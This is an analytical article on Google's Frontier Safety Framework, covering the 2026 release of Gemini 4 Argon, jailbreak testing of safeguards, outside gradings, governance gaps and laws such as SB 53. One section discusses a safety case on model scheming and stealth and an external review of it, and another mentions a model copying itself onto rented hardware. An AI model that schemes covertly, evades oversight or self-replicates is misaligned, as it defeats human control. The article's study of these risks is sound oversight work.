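In October 2026, Google could no longer rely on a lack of capability to justify releasing a model, Gemini 4 Argon. It reportedly could not rule out that the model had reached the cyber CCL or, because of biological threats, the CBRN CCL. It wrote safety cases for both CCLs and released the model.

Argon reportedly completed all 12 simulated attacks in Google's cyber evaluation, while the previous generation completed 5. These attacks were probably harder than the 12 single-skill challenges given to Gemini 3 Pro, since it solved 11 of those. Evaluators can cite a model's failures as evidence that it is still below the threshold, but a perfect score doesn't show how far its abilities extend beyond the test.

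The argument for release therefore had to rest on the safeguards. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers safeguards in training and in use, monitoring after launch, and action against abusive accounts. Google evaluated the coverage of its safeguards against cyber and biological misuse, and their robustness to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's protections. External testers reportedly tried to jailbreak the biological safeguards too. Such tests can reveal weaknesses, but even a good result has to be judged, because Google has not published a threshold for how much resistance is enough.

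Google widened access in stages. On 30 September, *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) reported that Google would extend access beyond the first cyber defenders once it was convinced that the model was robust enough. On 13 October, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented Google's approach to the model's safety the same day.

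The two stages show how much the acceptance test depends on who the users are. The first cyber defenders received the model without its usual guardrails, so the argument for release had to rest largely on the vetting and the small scale. For the public, it had to rest on safeguards that would withstand users Google hadn't vetted. Even when Google skips the full capability assessment for such a small release, its reviewers must be willing to accept the risk as if the model had reached a threshold. If that threshold is a CCL, their review includes a safety case.

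Google held back Argon's public release for a time, but this restricted access to the model and not its development. Google's findings on AI research gave it no reason to restrict Argon much further inside the company. It found no significant acceleration of the research process as a whole, and reported that some parts of the work were becoming automated while humans remained involved. This suggests that Argon was below both AI research CCLs. The misuse CCLs place no deployment condition on how Google's own staff use the model.

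## Do outside assessors treat the thresholds as hard limits?

Most outside assessors treat Google's thresholds as triggers for further safety work, and several fault the company for not committing to stop when a model reaches them. One early critic, however, read version 1.0 as a promise to halt. Two years later, a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) judged that Google had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments.

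### The critics of version 1.0

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reviewed the first version in *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* (2024). He compared it with Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies at the time and called it "weak and unambitious", agreeing with an earlier assessment by Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety practices. Mowshowitz still thought any framework was far better than none.

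Mowshowitz mainly complained that the thresholds were very high. A model at Google's first autonomy level could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented hardware. He wrote that a comparable ability at OpenAI would have meant stopping training. Google had also described several levels of protection without saying which level applied at each threshold. It aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute, compared with fourfold at Anthropic and twofold at OpenAI.

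Stein-Perlman pointed out that the word "commit" did not appear in the document. He doubted that Google could commit to the framework even if it wanted to, because the document didn't specify which safeguards would follow from which test results.

Mowshowitz understood Google to be promising to halt development and deployment if a model reached a critical capability level before the safeguards were ready, and not to resume until they were. That was somewhat stronger than Google's wording, which also allowed other responses.

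Google has since dealt with several of these complaints. Since version 2.0 it has recommended a security level for each misuse CCL, and version 3.0 added manipulation, which Mowshowitz had found missing. The tracked capability levels in version 3.1 partly address the complaint about high thresholds, since they trigger a response to less severe risks. Another complaint was about the fixed testing interval, which Google dropped instead of shortening. Google has kept only the release part of the promise that Mowshowitz thought he had found. It still won't release a model past a CCL until its reviewers accept the risk, but it no longer says it would halt development.

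### Is there still a duty to stop?

Recent assessors disagree about whether the thresholds are hard limits, partly because they ask different questions. In December 2025, METR examined version 3.0 of the framework for *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It listed Google among nine companies with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development. The second listing is surprising, since Google had by then removed its explicit statement about pausing development. But METR recorded which elements each policy contained without grading their strength. Google still required adequate security for further development, which may count as a condition even though Google decides what is adequate.

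The French non-profit SaferAI sets a more demanding standard. In July 2025, it graded the frameworks that companies had published that year, including version 2.0 of Google's. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), it used 65 criteria, scoring each from 0 per cent if the framework did not mention the principle to 100 per cent for exemplary implementation. Google scored 20 per cent, behind Anthropic (35), OpenAI (33) and Meta (22). SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said Google did some good safety research but made few solid commitments in its policies.

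That December, SaferAI's researchers assessed twelve companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). They wanted each company to state the most risk it would accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. They also wanted it to pair each warning sign with a measurable level of control, and to commit to pausing if it could not achieve that control. A threshold built this way would be a hard limit, but none of the twelve frameworks came close to meeting these criteria. Scores ran from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18, and every company scored below 25 per cent on defining the risk it would tolerate. For major steps such as pausing development, most frameworks used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate".

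These scores measure what companies have written down, so a careless company with a precise document might score higher than a careful one with a vague document. But the document matters most in judging whether a limit is hard, because a company can drop an unwritten limit without anyone outside noticing.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the most recent of these gradings in July 2026 and judged version 3.1. It gave seven experts evidence collected up to 3 June and averaged the letter grades they awarded in six domains. Google received a C overall (2.01, where 4.0 is an A), third behind Anthropic (2.66) and OpenAI (2.28). It also received a C for its safety framework, on criteria adapted from SaferAI's: how a company identifies and treats risks, whether it turns them into measurable thresholds, and who oversees the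 decisions. The panel credited Google's use of RAND's security levels but criticised the lack of measurable thresholds and recommended that Google reverse its "backsliding on pause commitments".

A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had given Google a lower overall grade, a C- (1.76). So the grade rose during a period in which Google removed the passage about pausing. The overall grade is a poor guide to whether the thresholds bind Google, because the safety framework is only one of six domains, the institute has changed some of the indicators and reviewers, and each reviewer decides how much weight to give an indicator.

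### Who can say no?

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a team member at the research organisation GovAI, calls the current version a meaningful improvement on its predecessors. The author particularly likes the tracked capability levels and the stronger security standard, and tentatively welcomes Google's choice to keep a single framework, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a separate one for legal compliance.

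The author is less impressed by the new governance section. The section says that Google has allocated responsibilities and escalation procedures, but not who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. It also says Google may involve outside parties "as needed", without specifying when or what they would see. The author considers the stealth threshold arguably the most important one to get right, but finds it unclear which tests would show that a model had reached it.

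Version 2.0 of the framework named three internal councils that might approve a response plan, but version 3.1 names none. Outside the framework, Google (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. This answers the simplest form of the objection, since a decision-making body does exist. It doesn't settle the Future of Life Institute's harder question of whether any internal body can halt a deployment independently of the company's executives. A launch forum also has no obvious role in deciding whether to continue training.

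### A safety case under outside review

Outsiders can rarely examine Google's safety cases, but Google DeepMind researchers published one about scheming, the covert pursuit of goals the developer did not intend. They argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. A model would need both a basic awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a top human to do so, and their tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

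*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examined the argument. Six reviewers spent about a day a week for three months searching each step for doubts that could overturn the conclusion, a method from other safety-critical industries. They praised the case as unusually explicit and commended Google for publishing its tests. But they could not tell whether Google had used the case in deciding to deploy the model or had meant it only as research.

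They also disputed the premise about stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. Each event required only one change that got past ordinary controls, and no skill at deception.

The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike examples are good but not conclusive. Both were accidents, and Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. CrowdStrike meets that threshold, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. A defender of the case could reply that companies recover from such accidents within days, while a scheming model would have to keep evading them. That reply addresses a slow takeover but not a single act of sabotage.

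The doubt matters for version 3.1 because one of its thresholds relies on the same two abilities, stealth and situational awareness. A model that can do serious damage without much stealth could be dangerous while below that threshold. Barrett and colleagues also found that the case did not define "severe harm", the same gap other assessors found in the framework.

### The defence of flexible thresholds

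The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Google belongs to, offers the fullest defence. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of threshold. Google's CCLs are enabling capability thresholds, which signal heightened risk. The second kind, an acceptable deployment or development threshold, then determines whether a model may go ahead with its safeguards in place.

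On this account, critics who expect Google to stop at a CCL are looking at the wrong threshold. That correction is fair, but their objection still applies to the second threshold, where Google's own staff judge whether the remaining risk is "acceptable".

The Frontier Model Forum attributes the lack of numbers to the state of the science. Nuclear engineers can often estimate the chance of an accident from records of how often components fail. AI developers have no such records for the disasters they worry about, so they rely on threat models and expert judgement.

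Scores from Stelling and colleagues support this argument for risk analysis and evaluation but undercut it for governance. They calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practices found among the twelve. It would score only 28 per cent on risk analysis and evaluation, which suggests that nobody in the industry yet knows how to do this well. On governance it would score 75 per cent, while the median company scored 20 per cent. Immature science may excuse a framework for leaving out a probability, but it doesn't explain why a framework fails to name the person who can refuse a release.

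It also doesn't explain why Google leaves "severe" undefined. A company can define how bad an outcome must be without knowing how likely it is. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. xAI uses more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in losses. Outsiders would know from such figures what a CCL was supposed to prevent, even though Google couldn't use them to determine when a model had reached it.

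Another defence is that a fixed rule may turn out to be wrong. Under a rule against releasing any model that might have reached a CCL, Google would have withheld Gemini 2.5 Deep Think for three months over a danger that it later concluded was absent. But releasing a dangerous model by mistake could be far worse, since nobody can undo a biological attack.

This is a strong reason to let companies correct their rules, but a weaker reason to leave the rules vague, because a company can openly change a precise rule and explain why. Stelling and colleagues complained that without change logs and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat. Google, for instance, removed the numerical example from its threshold for accelerating AI research and gave no specific reason.

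The Forum's last argument is that a standard fixed at one point in time could handicap a careful developer if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. The Forum admits that the alternative, judging each model by the risk it adds, may lead to "risk creep" as small increases accumulate. It suggests that developers commit to being at least as strict as the current ecosystem and share enough information for others to check that they are. Google's security rules include something like the first of these, but Google keeps its safety cases internal.

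The Frontier Model Forum writes that deciding which trade-offs between risk and benefit are acceptable ultimately requires public discussion and input from many groups. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, Google leaves that decision to its own governance process.

### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI, Google's two closest competitors, have faced the same choices. The table compares Google's Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2 and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework 2, the versions that were current when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026.

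| Company | Duty to stop | Adjustment to rivals' conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Google | No release past a CCL until internal reviewers accept the risk; no explicit hold on development | May take into account rivals' equally capable models and their weaker protection |
| Anthropic | Replaced its commitment to pause unilaterally with a promise to consider pausing, depending on competitors | May justify going ahead partly by comparing its risks with competitors'; needs approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust if this plays a major role |
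| OpenAI | No release at its "High" threshold, and a halt to development at "Critical", until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk | May relax safeguards if a rival releases a similar model without comparable ones, under published conditions |

OpenAI's duty to stop is the clearest, because it covers development as well as release. It is still not a hard limit. OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendations of its internal safety advisers, although a board committee can reverse that decision.

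Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all leave room to respond to rivals. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found that six companies indicate in their frameworks that they consider risk relative to competitors' models. The three companies set different conditions. To lower its requirements, OpenAI must confirm that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic makes the decision harder by sending it to its board and to the trust. Google's framework does not name anyone who must approve such a comparison.

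Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has said he would support a pause in frontier development, and Anthropic and OpenAI have also endorsed the option. The Future of Life Institute points out that all three companies would stop only if many companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under verifiable terms.

### Who could hold Google to its text?

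Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the institute's findings as a sign that voluntary safety rules were eroding before governments had put a lasting alternative in place. The rules that do exist give outsiders some leverage, mostly over what Google publishes.

Google's most explicit promise to stop is in the commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, which Google signed but did not write. Signatories pledged not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. The pledge is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it.

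In August 2025, 60 UK parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had made the model available in March without publishing its safety documentation, then published a model card about three weeks later. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked the model. This addressed whether the model had been tested, but the letter's complaint was largely about how late and how little Google had told the public.

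California has gone further with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, applies safeguards, and reviews them before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. But it lets developers set their own thresholds and imposes no general duty to stop.

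A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for Google. Stelling and colleagues add that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. The law may also encourage companies to write vaguely, since a company that wrote only that it "may" act is hard to fine for not acting.

SB 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which Google signed in 2025, would make it harder for Google to weaken its framework without disclosing the change, but neither stops Google from doing so openly. Under SB 53, a developer that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new text with a justification, but it doesn't need anyone's permission. The Code similarly allows revisions as long as the company records what it changed and why.

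The Code is stricter about the thresholds themselves. Signatories must base decisions to develop, release or use a model on whether its risks are acceptable. They must also define risk tiers that "are measurable" (quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*), including at least one that the model has not reached. Google's published framework has only one CCL for CBRN and one for cyber, and the company could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon had reached both. It would then seem to need a higher tier in each domain, unless it has defined one in documents for the EU's AI Office.

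Employees may be best placed to notice a breach. SB 53 protects certain staff who report violations to the authorities, and it requires an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies also hope to launch a standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. It could agree on common minimum safeguards, which would ease the worry about careless rivals, but the companies that founded it would be assessing themselves.

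Illinois Senate Bill 315 provides a more independent check by requiring large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. The Future of Life Institute lists it among state laws in force or due to take effect. Google's own framework doesn't describe any audits. An auditor could establish whether Google had written a safety case and whether the right people had reviewed it before release, but would find it much harder to show that the reviewers were wrong to call the remaining risk acceptable.
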